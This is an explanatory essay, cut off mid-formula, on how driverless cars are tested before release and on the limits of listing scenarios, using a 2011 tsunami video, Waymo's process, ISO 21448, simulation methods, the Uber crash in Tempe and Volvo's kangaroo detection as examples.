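# Unforeseen driving scenarios, such as tsunamis, and the limits of testing driverless cars before release

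## The tsunami question and how driverless cars are tested before release

In a driverless car, an automated driving system does all the driving. Its hardware and software steer, brake and monitor the road, and no human is ready to take over. A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers. Before a company lets passengers in, it uses simulators, private tracks and public roads to test the system in situations its engineers have listed. The engineers cannot list every situation, and specialists disagree about how much that matters and what to do about it. Since 2016, a short film of a tsunami has served as an example of the problem.

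### The video and its path to designers

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake caused a tsunami that hit the north-east coast of Japan. SoraNews24's *Previously unseen CCTV footage of March 2011 tsunami is intense* (2013) describes footage from Yamada, a town in Iwate Prefecture, in which several drivers on a busy road suddenly stop and make U-turns. One driver notices late and stops with the water barely 100 metres ahead of him. He begins a three-point turn and escapes at the last moment from a flood that is carrying entire houses.

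In 2016 a Reddit user posted a short clip of a driver in Japan turning his car around just ahead of a tsunami, which raised the question of what a self-driving car would do in his place. The clip is probably the Yamada footage, since the descriptions match, but nobody who shared it named the town. Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, discussed the question in a blog post, *How would a robocar handle an oncoming tsunami?*, which had replies from readers by 30 March 2016. He predicted that developers would hear of such events and add them to their simulators. Robohub (2016), a robotics site, republished the post on 19 April.

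Yoav Hollander, an engineer who works on verification, the checking of complex systems against their requirements, then discussed the clip in *The Tesla crash, Tsunamis and spec errors*, published on the Foretellix blog on 5 July 2016. He was already collecting hazards for automated vehicles, but he wrote that he "certainly did not consider Tsunamis" among them until he read Templeton's post.

Tsunamis were a known danger by 2016, and film of the 2011 disaster had been seen around the world. Scientific American's *Trapped in a Car during the Japan Tsunami* presented a dashcam recording of vehicles floating in streets that had flooded before motorists could react. Hollander's list nevertheless omitted the hazard. A designer can also know of a hazard and leave it out on purpose. One reader of Templeton's post argued that if every sensor on a car showed a huge wall of fast water, the software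 should assume that the sensors had failed, and that the real event was too rare to worry about.

### From requirements to driverless operation

In an October 2020 document, Waymo, the robotaxi company that began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, described how it prepares for a release. The document's figures are old, but the order of the steps still shows how such preparation works.

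Engineers start from the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the maker says the system may drive. They derive requirements from it. Waymo (2020) explains that a system whose domain includes motorways needs forward sensors with a longer range than it would need on residential streets with a limit of 25 miles per hour. Engineers also carry out a hazard analysis, looking for ways the system could cause harm and writing further requirements to prevent each one. Defining the domain does not by itself keep the car from encountering a tsunami, because a coast road on a dry afternoon can meet every condition just before a tsunami hits.

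The next stage is simulation. Waymo's engineers based some of their virtual tests on recordings from public roads and others on recordings from closed courses, and invented the rest. One programme tested the software in thousands of situations where only immediate braking or steering would avoid a crash, and compared it with a simulated driver whose reaction times and braking were based on data from real people. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes the procedure for a new version. Engineers run the candidate software on all the tests for a given operational design domain, score each run for collisions and serious injuries, and compare the total with an acceptance criterion. They repeat selected tests with a real car on a closed course.

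On public roads, the company first drives a new area manually. It then lets the system drive with a trained operator on board who can take control, and removes the operator only after formally deciding that the car is ready. When the operator takes over, engineers simulate what the car would have done otherwise. They also run new software against old driving logs, which lets them cover far more distance than the fleet could drive. By September 2020, Waymo had logged over 20 million self-driving miles but only 74,000 without a human driver, so a person was on board for more than 99 per cent of the miles that informed its decisions about readiness.

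Driverless cars also rely on remote assistance and a minimal risk condition. In remote assistance, staff elsewhere respond to the car's requests for help while it keeps driving itself. The minimal risk condition is the stable state, usually a stop, that the car should reach when it cannot continue, whether because a part has failed or because it has left its operational design domain. Templeton pointed out that stopping in front of a tsunami would be the wrong choice.

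It is harder to learn how a company decides to remove the safety driver. *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (2024) notes that Waymo describes a rigorous release process but does not disclose the specific requirements for leaving the test track or removing the safety driver. California regulators have since set parts of the sequence. Under rules announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying for commercial deployment. Each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that hardware, software and operations are safe.

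A United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving reported in *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation does not set a long list of fixed test scenarios. In March, Japan's representative said the drafts relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of cars in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a session record on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation. Manufacturers must still show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible, according to UN News (2026). The company therefore largely decides what to test and could leave out an important scenario.

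### One scenario in detail: a car cutting in

A scenario describes a sequence of events on the road that engineers can use to test a car, varying values such as speeds and distances. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) gives an everyday example from a production vehicle's recordings. The recording car follows another car in the right-hand lane at a steady speed. A third car overtakes the recording car on the left, moves into the space between the two cars and slows down. Later, the third car speeds up again, returns to the left lane and overtakes the car in front.

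A verbal description of the sequence could fit a harmless version or a deadly one, because the danger depends on speeds and distances. Reichenbächer and colleagues therefore fit mathematical curves to the recorded movements so that a simulator can replay the manoeuvre.

Invented numbers make the point. Suppose an automated car travels at 100 km/h and another car moves in ahead of it at 80 km/h and holds that speed. The gap shrinks by about 5.6 metres every second. If the system needs half a second to react and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the distance it uses up before the speeds match is

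*d = vt + v²/2a* = 5.6 × 0.5 + 5.6²/(2 × 3) ≈ 8 metres.

A gap of 20 metres leaves plenty of room, but at 6 metres the same braking would end in a collision, so the car must brake harder.

Suppose the written requirement is that the car must avoid contact with a driver who cuts in whenever the gap is at least 10 metres, the speed difference is at most 20 km/h and the other driver holds a steady speed. Verification checks whether the system meets its written requirements, so engineers run such cut-ins and look for contact. Validation, the later stage, checks whether a system built to those requirements is safe in real use. If drivers in a particular city tend to cut in and brake immediately, the automated car could pass every verification test and still run into them. This would be a specification error, because the fault is in the requirement. Waymo's questions for validation include "did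 we select the correct scenarios?"

Coverage measures how much of a defined set of scenarios the engineers have tested. For a car cutting in, they might divide the gaps from 10 to 60 metres into ten bands and the speed differences from 0 to 20 km/h into eight, which gives 80 combinations. Testing 72 of them gives a coverage of 90 per cent. The figure does not account for anything outside these combinations, so it could reach 100 per cent even if the engineers never tested a mattress sliding off the other car's roof or its driver braking immediately after cutting in.

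### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

The ISO 26262 family of standards covers faults, such as a brake that loses power. When a car faces a tsunami, however, every part may be working as its makers intended. ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards of that sort (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022). Its examples include a system that cannot perceive its surroundings correctly, software that copes badly with varied sensor input or weather, and decisions that people do not expect. A draft of the standard (ISO, 2021) also lists an incomplete specification as a possible cause, such as when a car cannot handle uncommon road signs because its designers' specification has gaps.

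Developers who follow the standard sort each scenario relevant to their system into one of four areas, depending on whether they know of it and whether it leads the system into hazardous behaviour.

| Area | Scenarios | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | Enlarge this area by repairing hazards from area 2 |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Evaluate the risk of each; change the car or restrict its use until the risk is acceptable |
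| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | Search for these scenarios, and show by statistics that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | Nothing to repair; exploration may bring some of these into area 1 |

Discovering a scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2, and a repair then moves it to area 1. Hollander discovered a scenario by reading Templeton's post, but that did not make any car safer. The size of each area also reflects only how many scenarios it contains. Reichenbächer and colleagues stress that risk depends on how often a scenario occurs and how severe the harm is, so one common hazard left in area 2 may endanger more people than a thousand rare ones in area 3.

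Developers usually measure the risk from scenarios that nobody has thought of indirectly, by driving a long way on real roads, without choosing what will happen, and counting how often the system behaves dangerously. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain the calculation with the standard's example of an automatic emergency brake that sometimes brakes for no reason and so risks a collision from behind. The developer divides the total distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the yearly number of rear-end collisions to get *B*, the average distance between such collisions. Needless braking should happen no more than once per *B* on average. If needless braking events are independent and occur at a constant average rate of one per *B*, the chance of driving 3*B* without one is *e*⁻³, or about 5 per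 cent. Driving 3*B* without needless braking therefore supports, with 95 per cent confidence, the claim that the true rate is no higher than one per *B*.

This method works tolerably for a driver aid that errs fairly often. Betschinske and colleagues report that for higher levels of automation, it gives test distances that are too long to be feasible. They reviewed the known ways of reducing the distance and found that all have substantial gaps and none fully replaces driving on real roads. The method also assumes that the test roads represent the roads on which the cars will later drive. A fleet in Phoenix, where Waymo ran its driverless service in 2020, gathers no evidence about tsunamis however far it drives.

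Developers must therefore keep looking for unforeseen scenarios after release. According to its foreword, the 2022 edition of the ISO standard added a clause on the operation phase. The clause requires developers to plan how they will monitor cars in the field, and to do so before the first customer uses one. In the United States, a defect found this way can lead to a recall, which is a formal notice to the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, of a safety defect and its remedy. The remedy may be a software update.

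### Unlisted, untested and mishandled scenarios

A driverless car may do something dangerous in an odd situation for any of three reasons, and each calls for a different fix. The reason people tend to give is that its makers never foresaw the situation.

An *unlisted* scenario is one the designers never wrote down, whether or not other people knew of it. Hollander's tsunami is a clear example. More testing of the scenarios already on the list would never have revealed it; somebody had to think of it, read about it or encounter it on the road.

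An *untested* scenario is one the designers have written down but have not tested, or have tested only in an easier form. For example, a company might list cut-ins on wet roads but run all its cut-in tests on dry ones. Templeton expected many strange events to be listed but untested for a time, because simulation programmers work on the most likely ones first. The gap results from a lack of effort or priority, and a developer can find it by comparing the list with the test records.

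A scenario is *mishandled* if the designers listed and tested it, but the car still gets it wrong on the road. For example, a car may pass every simulated cut-in at 20 metres, then mistake a real merging car for one that is staying in its lane and brake too late. Since the scenario is already on the list, the engineers have to improve the car or find out why the test was easier than real driving.

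The labels depend on the developer's work as much as on the event, so outsiders often cannot apply them. Hollander's post was mainly about a fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, a driver aid that still needed an attentive human. An analysis he quotes suggested that the radar had mistaken a high trailer for an overhead road sign. The scenario was mishandled if Tesla's engineers had listed and tested a high trailer approached from the side, and unlisted if they had never written it down. Hollander left open whether they had considered it. Settling such a question requires the company's own lists and test records, and Waymo, for one, calls its specific scenarios and metrics proprietary.

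## The case for imagining and simulating every scenario

Templeton thought a driverless car would probably handle a tsunami "very well". In *How would a robocar handle an oncoming tsunami?* he conceded that a car built with little thought of tsunamis might well just stop, but he expected simulation to prepare cars for such an event.

### Why Templeton expected cars to cope

In Templeton's account, developers program every situation they can think of, even impossible ones, and test each revision of the software in all of them. They add whatever their own cars have encountered and anything that caused their software or another driver to make an error. They also take situations from police reports, news stories and film chases. Templeton expected programmers to include some very strange events just for fun. He claimed that the situations still missing would become so improbable that a car would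 hardly ever meet one and do the wrong thing, though he did not claim that the collection would ever be complete.

Suppose an event of kind *i* happens with probability *pᵢ* per mile, and a car whose makers never considered it responds dangerously with probability *qᵢ*. The risk per mile from unlisted events is then the sum of *pᵢqᵢ* over every kind of event that developers have not listed. When they add an event to the list and correct the car's response, its term drops out of the sum. The sum keeps falling as long as new kinds of event do not appear on the roads faster than developers add old ones. Common events should also drop out early, since somebody is likely to film them first. How quickly the sum falls depends on how many rare kinds of event there are, which critics of the argument dispute.

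Templeton also thought a driverless car was physically well equipped to escape a tsunami. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, gives the car a three-dimensional picture of the road ahead, and its map stores the road's expected shape, so a wall of water and debris would show up as a difference between the two. He reasoned that developers would probably have written some logic for retreating from a car coming the wrong way, and that a wave looks a bit like that, except that it fills both lanes.

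The car might not even have to turn round. People reverse timidly, but software need not, and an electric car may be able to go as fast backwards as forwards. Invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose the water is 100 metres away and moves at 8 metres per second, and the car can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared in either direction. While the car gets up to the speed of the water, the gap shrinks by

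*v²/2a* = 8²/(2 × 3) ≈ 11 metres.

A car that reverses at once keeps a gap of about 89 metres. A car that first spends 10 seconds on a three-point turn loses another 80 metres and escapes with about 9 metres to spare. If the turn takes 12 seconds, the water catches it. Reversing loses its advantage if traffic blocks the road behind, as it could have on the busy road in Yamada. Templeton also acknowledged that some cars have poorer sensors at the back than at the front.

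A car can compare its sensors with one another to help distinguish a real wall of water from a sensor failure. The reader who wanted software to assume a failure was right that failures are far more common than tsunamis, so failure is the better guess if the car has no other information. But suppose that failures of the whole sensor set are 1,000 times as common as tsunamis, and that only one such failure in a million makes the cameras, lidar and radar all show the same wall in the same place. A real wall would produce that agreement nearly every time, so the odds after seeing it are 1,000 to 1 in favour of water. Real conditions would weaken this result, because smooth water is harder for every type of sensor to detect, as Templeton told another reader, and cameras do worse at night.

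In reply to the objection, Templeton conceded that general-purpose software might choose caution unless the picture fitted a reliable pattern. He suspected that developers would therefore ask when a car needs to reverse very fast. They would have to simulate both broken sensors and real floods to find out where the software should set the threshold between the two.

Hollander's experience only partly fits the argument, because a blog post alerted him to tsunamis only five years after the disaster. Published stories also tend to record what troubles people. Zhu (2025), in *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality*, a doctoral thesis written in collaboration with Volkswagen, notes that scenarios reconstructed from accident records are biased towards human drivers. One of Zhu's rare scenarios is a guardrail that casts strips of light on the road, which a car may mistake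 for lane markings. A human driver would hardly notice the strips, so nobody would post a video of them.

The list can also go out of date when the software changes. A car that gets its traffic sign data from a map is unaffected by a sticker on a sign, as Zhu points out, but the sticker becomes a hazard once a new release has the car read signs with a camera.

### Hollander's scenario catalogue

Hollander agreed that developers would simulate such events, and he wanted the whole industry to pool them. In his Foretellix post he drew on an article by Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner of Carnegie Mellon University. Their list of exceptions a car might meet included stolen traffic signs, armadillos and "the occasional plague of locusts". They doubted that a process that starts by writing down every requirement could cope with so many. Hollander concluded that a good requirements document is necessary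 but will always contain omissions and errors, and he proposed an ever-growing catalogue of scenarios to go with it.

Manufacturers would test each new software release against the catalogue of scenarios, mostly in simulation, with a smaller selection run on physical test platforms. They could also try out prototypes on it, and might use it to train systems that learn from data. Regulators would use a representative subset to assess and certify cars.

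Hollander expected most of the scenarios to come from people imagining basic building blocks. Software could extract others from recordings of real driving, though he conceded that this "will probably not get you the Tsunami". He also hoped that software could add particular details to general patterns of hazard. Zhu later developed a more systematic way to imagine scenarios, in which experts take an ordinary scenario, work out which manoeuvres would be hazardous in it, and then ask what conditions could lead a car to make them. Templeton's question about backing up fast also starts with a manoeuvre and leads to an event. Experts who asked when it would be dangerous for a car to stand still might think of a tsunami without having seen an example.

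To run the catalogue, Hollander wanted a system that could indefinitely generate random variants of each scenario and random mixtures of several. It would check every run automatically, so that no engineer had to watch for collisions, and record how much of the defined space the runs had covered. Ideally, it would then choose further tests to fill the gaps. Most runs should also be repeatable, because an engineer who cannot reproduce a failure will struggle to find its cause or confirm that a later release has fixed it. Scenarios should be written in a declarative language, in which an author states what should happen and the software works out how.

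One reader of the post liked the idea of an open catalogue, since no one has all the good ideas, but expected manufacturers to keep their scenarios to themselves as a competitive advantage. Hollander answered that they could share the tests and compete on how cheaply they passed them, much as they already do with crash-test ratings. Another reader wanted to combine events, such as a tsunami hitting while a car flees a plague of locusts behind an unusually high trailer. Hollander agreed that people would have to write scenarios as parts that software could combine, and admitted that the word "catalog" suggested something much simpler.

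### Ten conditions with five values each

Once scenarios can be combined, their number grows very quickly. If engineers describe a drive by ten conditions, such as the car's speed, the light, the temperature, the precipitation and the wetness of the road, and allow five values for each, there are about 9.8 million combinations. For wetness, they could use the five values in *Enumeration Wetness* (2022) from ASAM, an association that publishes standards for vehicle testing and simulation: dry, moist, wet with puddles, covered with water, and covered to a depth of more than 5 centimetres.

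Ten conditions with five possible values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. At 30 seconds per run, one simulator would need more than nine years to run them all. A thousand simulators would finish in under three and a half days. But an eleventh condition would multiply the work by five, and five values can describe a condition such as speed only crudely.

Constraints remove the combinations that make no sense. Suppose precipitation can be none, light rain, heavy rain, light snow or heavy snow, and temperature can be −10, 0, 10, 20 or 30 °C. These two conditions form 25 pairs. Ruling out snow at 10 °C or above removes six pairs, and ruling out rain at −10 °C removes two more. The total number of combinations falls to 17 × 5⁸, or about 6.6 million.

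Sampling cuts the number much further. Engineers can choose several dozen runs that together pair every value of each condition with every value of every other condition. They can also draw cases at random, which finds common faults but tends to miss rare ones. If one case in a thousand fails, 10,000 random draws from the original 9.8 million will almost certainly include a failure. But if the car fails only when eight of the ten conditions take particular values, 25 cases fail, and 10,000 draws have about a 2.5 per cent chance of including one.

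A sample also supports conclusions about untested cases only if the car behaves consistently. Engineers would like to test the hardest version of a scenario and assume that the car can manage the easier ones. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested eight openly available autopilots and found that this assumption was false for most of them. Such a car might avoid a driver who cuts in 10 metres ahead but hit one who cuts in 15 metres ahead.

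Engineers can run any number of combinations, but none will include a tsunami unless somebody adds one. The top value on ASAM's depth scale covers anything above 5 centimetres, which in principle includes 10 metres of water. But the scale describes the state of the road surface and has no setting for a moving front or floating debris. Once somebody adds a wave, Hollander's method can generate thousands of tests from it, with the wave arriving in the dark, on a bend or while a lorry blocks the road behind.

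### Rare-event simulation

Rare-event simulation estimates how often danger would arise in ordinary traffic, whereas counting failures across all combinations gives a bizarre case the same weight as an everyday one. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues applied the method to complete driving systems, from the sensors to the steering. They simulated six vehicles on about 2 kilometres of Interstate 80 in California.

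Let *X* be a full description of one simulated run. In their experiment it contained the starting position, angle and speed of each vehicle and 404 numbers that determined how the surrounding drivers behaved. A safety measure *f* reduces each run to a single number. O'Kelly and colleagues used the shortest time to collision during the run, so a low *f(X)* means a crash or a close call. A distribution *P₀* specifies how likely each *X* is in normal traffic. They learned the drivers' behaviour from recorded motorway traffic and chose the ranges of the starting conditions themselves. They then estimated

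*p* = *P₀*(*f(X)* ≤ *γ*),

which is the probability that an ordinary run turns out at least as dangerous as a threshold *γ*.

The direct method is to draw many runs from *P₀* and count how many fall below the threshold. An estimate with a relative error of *ε* needs roughly 1/(*pε²*) runs. If *p* is one in 100,000 and the engineers want an error of about 10 per cent, they need about 10 million runs.

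O'Kelly and colleagues reduced the number by sampling from an altered distribution in which dangerous runs are more common. They built this distribution in rounds, each time drawing a batch of runs, picking out the most dangerous 1 per cent and shifting the distribution towards runs like those. In the final estimate they corrected for the distortion by weighting each dangerous run by its probability under *P₀* divided by its probability under the altered distribution. If the alteration makes a crash 20 times as likely, that crash counts as one-twentieth of a crash.

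The altered distribution boxed in the tested car with surrounding vehicles and made those behind it 20 per cent faster. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as direct sampling. For one of the rarest events measured, 100,000 runs with either method gave an estimate of 20 per million, with a standard error of 14 for direct sampling and 9 for the altered distribution. Building the altered distribution first took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs, which reduces the saving.

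Such a search can find only scenarios that *P₀* allows. Starting speeds in the experiment lay between 10 and 20 metres per second, and the altered distribution could only favour some speeds within that range over others. A run that is impossible under *P₀* has a weight of zero and adds nothing to the estimate. No values of *X* can describe a tsunami, because *X* has no entry for water. An engineer could add an entry for a wave but would also have to state how often waves occur, and the estimated risk would be only as accurate as that figure. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their method is most useful when *P₀* is accurate, but add that it can still find dangerous scenarios efficiently when *P₀* is wrong. This helps if engineers have misjudged how often people brake hard, but not if they have left something out of *X*.

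### Scenario languages and shared databases

Hollander got much of the language he had asked for. ASAM publishes OpenSCENARIO DSL, a programming language for describing scenarios, and released version 2.2.0 on 19 March 2026. ASAM (2026) lists Foretellix among its authors, along with BMW, Bosch, Siemens and Volvo. Scenario writers set constraints, and supporting tools generate variants within them (ASAM, 2026). One scenario can call others in sequence or in parallel, so it could combine the locusts, the trailer and the tsunami. ASAM's *Workflows for content or model developers* explains how to write scenarios that check themselves and how to measure progress against coverage goals.

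The language has a vocabulary of ready-made elements, and ASAM's *Environment actors* includes air, rain, snow, wind and fog in its description of weather. Users who need an object or action that ASAM has not defined must add it themselves. The language also has no built-in function for how parameter values are distributed, so anyone who wants to estimate risk must get *P₀* from another source. ASAM says it designed the language to help engineers identify "potential unknowns". Automatic variation can do this in a limited sense, by revealing that a combination of familiar conditions is unexpectedly dangerous.

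Shared databases hold the scenarios themselves. *Augmenting scenario description languages* (2024), a paper from the University of Warwick, describes a database called Safety Pool, which holds a quarter of a million scenarios written in the university's own scenario language. That is about 2.6 per cent of the number of combinations in the ten-condition example, and it is not a count of the different kinds of event in the database. The European Union has also funded SUNRISE, a project that worked on giving developers common access to several scenario databases. Waymo, however, still treats its own scenarios as proprietary.

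Developers who share scenarios may still disagree about which cars are safe. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested four autopilots by two methods in the same simulator and got significantly different assessments. In one method, every test leaves the car a safe way out. The other, a public benchmark called the Carla Leaderboard, does not separate avoidable failures from unavoidable ones. A tsunami test would need to make that distinction. In the reversing example, a car with the water only 5 metres away cannot escape, so failing that test would not indicate a fault in the software.

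### Generative simulators and the realism of water

To simulate a tsunami in a conventional simulator, programmers have to model the water, the debris and the sensor readings themselves. Generative simulators do much of this work. Waymo (2026) introduced one called the Waymo World Model, which it adapted from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos, and Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change a scene by typing a description, rearranging the road and its traffic, or driving a different route from the recorded one. Waymo's published examples include a tornado, a drive out of a raging fire, and a suburban cul-de-sac under stagnant flood water with furniture floating in it. Transport Topics reports that Wayve, a British developer, has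 announced a similar simulator and that Tesla says it has built one.

This partly answers Hollander's concession about recorded driving. A robotaxi fleet may never record a tsunami, but a model trained on other people's videos can draw on events the fleet never recorded. Waymo says that its model can also convert footage from an ordinary camera into a simulation of what its car's sensors would have registered. Waymo's examples are scenic drives in Norway, Utah and California. In principle an engineer could feed in the dashcam recording from the 2011 tsunami, which would be close to what Templeton predicted. But someone would still have to think of simulating a tsunami, whether from a recording or a typed prompt.

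The scenes could also look convincing but be wrong. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls the company's virtual environments "physically correct", but the 2026 announcement reports no comparison of the generated floods, fires or tornadoes with real ones. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, argues that only testing can show whether such models are good enough and that companies do too little of it. She objects most strongly to using simulated data both to build the models and to validate them. Koopman asks in the same article where the "ground truth" is when one AI system learns from another. Waymo responded that internal benchmarks showed its model to be the most realistic so far. It also cited its crash record, but a good record in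 ordinary traffic does not show that the simulated water moves realistically.

Axios also reports that Waabi, another developer, gives its simulator a realism score of 99.7 per cent, using its own method of comparing how its vehicle drives in simulation and in reality. Such a comparison is better evidence than how a scene looks, but it requires a real drive that matches the simulated one, and no company can send a test car into a tsunami to record one.

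Small errors in a simulator's physics could change the result of a flood test, because shallow water can lift a car. A 2-tonne car floats once it displaces 2 cubic metres of water. If it were a watertight box with a base of 9 square metres, it would float when the water reached about 22 centimetres above its underside. A real car leaks and is not a box, but a simulator that let the car's tyres keep their grip in half a metre of water could record an escape from a flood that would carry the real car away.

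Hydraulic engineers model water on roads from physical principles. *WETSAFE Ergebnisbericht*, the results report of an Austrian research project, describes a detailed digital copy of motorway infrastructure, made partly from laser scans, which researchers used to simulate how rain forms films, runs off and causes local flooding. The project dealt with heavy rain, which is much easier to model than a wave full of wreckage, and Waymo's announcement does not mention a hydraulic model behind its flood scene. Developers could check some parts of a simulated flood without waiting for a disaster, for example by parking a car beside real floodwater and comparing its lidar and camera readings with generated ones. This would test how the water appears to the sensors, but they would need separate experiments to test whether the simulated water, debris and car move correctly.

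## The case that no list of scenarios can be complete

Templeton and Hollander wanted developers to keep adding to their lists of scenarios. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) doubted that any process beginning with a list could account for everything a car might meet on the road.

### Koopman and Wagner's objection to complete requirements

Car makers have traditionally developed safety-critical software through the V process. On the left side of the V, engineers write down everything the system must do and split those requirements into smaller ones for each part. On the right side, they test the parts, and then the whole car, against the matching requirements. The process is good at finding software that departs from its requirements, but it does not reveal a missing requirement, because nobody writes a test for it.

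In an ordinary car, the driver makes up for such gaps. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that the human remains responsible when the car gets into a situation its makers never considered. A driverless car has to handle that situation itself.

The exceptions that Hollander quoted from Koopman and Wagner in his Foretellix post included armadillos, locusts and bad weather, such as flooding, fog, smoke and tornadoes. Some involved people breaking traffic rules, such as driving the wrong way on a divided highway. Others were local customs, such as the "Pittsburgh Left", in which a driver turns left ahead of oncoming traffic just as the light goes green. Koopman and Wagner did not expect the V process to cover so many exceptions rigorously, "at least in the immediate future".

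Their list included flooding, but a designer working from it could still have overlooked tsunamis. A natural requirement for floods is that the car must not drive into standing water, and a car could meet that requirement while stopped in the path of an approaching wave.

Koopman later returned to the problem with William Widen, a law professor. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), they say that the terminology of industry safety standards emphasises reducing the risk from specific, identified hazards and carries over assumptions from cars with a human supervisor. They want to revise the definition of safety, partly because driverless cars operate in an open world, where no one can list in advance everything a car may encounter.

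Marko and colleagues make a stronger claim, that it is "inherently impossible" to define an operational design domain completely. To keep the specification finite, engineers must decide which parts of the world matter to the car and leave out the rest. But anything physically possible can happen, so they will always leave out something that could matter. Even on a motorway, where traffic is comparatively simple, designers might leave out cyclists and pedestrians because the law bans them, although they could still appear there.

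In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch, a car-parts maker, reach a similar conclusion by considering what a car's cameras record. Their example is an ordinary junction, which engineers can describe by its lanes, signs and traffic. The camera images also depend on the light, the weather, and the colour and texture of every object. At the level of individual pixels, the number of possible combinations is practically infinite.

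This argument is sound, but it does not show that driverless cars are dangerous. No driving instructor can list every situation either, and learners still become tolerably safe drivers. Whether driverless cars are dangerous depends on how much harm comes from the situations their designers left out.

Koopman and Wagner wanted engineers to keep using requirements. They suggested separating the most complex driving functions from simpler safety functions that monitor them, so that engineers could apply established methods to the simpler part. The monitor's requirements could be much shorter, since a rule against hitting solid objects need not name every object. Engineers would still have to decide what the monitor should do in an emergency, and one that could only stop the car would not help it escape a tsunami.

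### Omissions, wrong requirements and a changing world

People may call a list of scenarios incomplete because it omits an event, because one of its requirements is wrong, or because the world has changed since it was written, and each of these faults needs a different remedy.

Developers deal with omissions by searching for more events, as Hollander proposed with his scenario catalogue, but a longer catalogue does not correct a wrong requirement, such as the cut-in rule based on an assumed steady speed. Engineers have to compare such assumptions with what drivers do.

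Changes in the world can make a good list out of date. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which developers did not foresee and many collections of training images lack. A car trained on those images would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian. The rider may be moving several times as fast as someone on foot, so a prediction based on walking speed could be badly wrong. Marko and colleagues mention new traffic signs and rules. Developers cannot list a sign before anyone has designed it, so they have to keep watching the roads and updating their cars after release.

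### The Tempe crash and Volvo's kangaroos

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. According to a report released during the investigation, the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Fortune, 2019).

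According to the NTSB's final report, Uber's software predicted an object's path partly by assigning it a goal based on its type. A vehicle in a lane would normally get the goal of continuing along that lane. According to Marquette University Law School's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunctions May Not Be So Complicated After All* (2020), pedestrians on a crosswalk got the goal of crossing the street. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk got no explicit goal. The software could still predict from their movement that they would cross, but only if it continued to classify them as pedestrians.

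The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and over the next few seconds the software labelled her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, switching several times. Each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the lane beside the car. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it placed her partly in the car's path and planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, it predicted that she would be fully in the way, and steering around her was no longer possible.

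Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because the company was worried about false alarms. The car covered nearly 19 metres in that second. After that, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether, which was no longer possible. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down until about a second before the crash, while her phone was streaming a television programme.

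The missing goal was an omission, while the rules for discarding positions and delaying the brakes were bad requirements that Uber had chosen. The crash did not involve an exotic event. The city had put up signs forbidding people to cross there, one about 30 feet from the crash site, so someone had clearly foreseen that people might try. The crash in Tempe shows that designers can leave out something common, which is a different problem from there being endless rare events. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe.

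Volvo's kangaroos are a milder case, because the company had them on its list but put off detecting them. In 2015 a Volvo team filmed kangaroos by the roadside in the Australian Capital Territory, and Volvo Cars said the recordings would help it develop a system to detect them. Australian roads had more than 20,000 kangaroo strikes a year. CarAdvice's *Volvo Animal Detection* reports that the first version of the system concentrated on larger animals such as moose and cows, which cause the worst injuries to people in the car.

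After 18 months of work, the system still could not detect kangaroos reliably, according to the World Economic Forum (2017). Just Auto explains that the system used the road surface as a reference point, which had worked for large animals in Sweden. A kangaroo in mid-air looked farther away than it was, then looked closer when it landed.

Simple geometry can produce this error. Suppose a camera at height *h* sees an animal at distance *d* with its feet at height *z* above the road, and the software assumes that the feet are on the ground. The line of sight past the feet meets the road farther on, so the software calculates the distance as

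*d′* = *dh*/(*h* − *z*).

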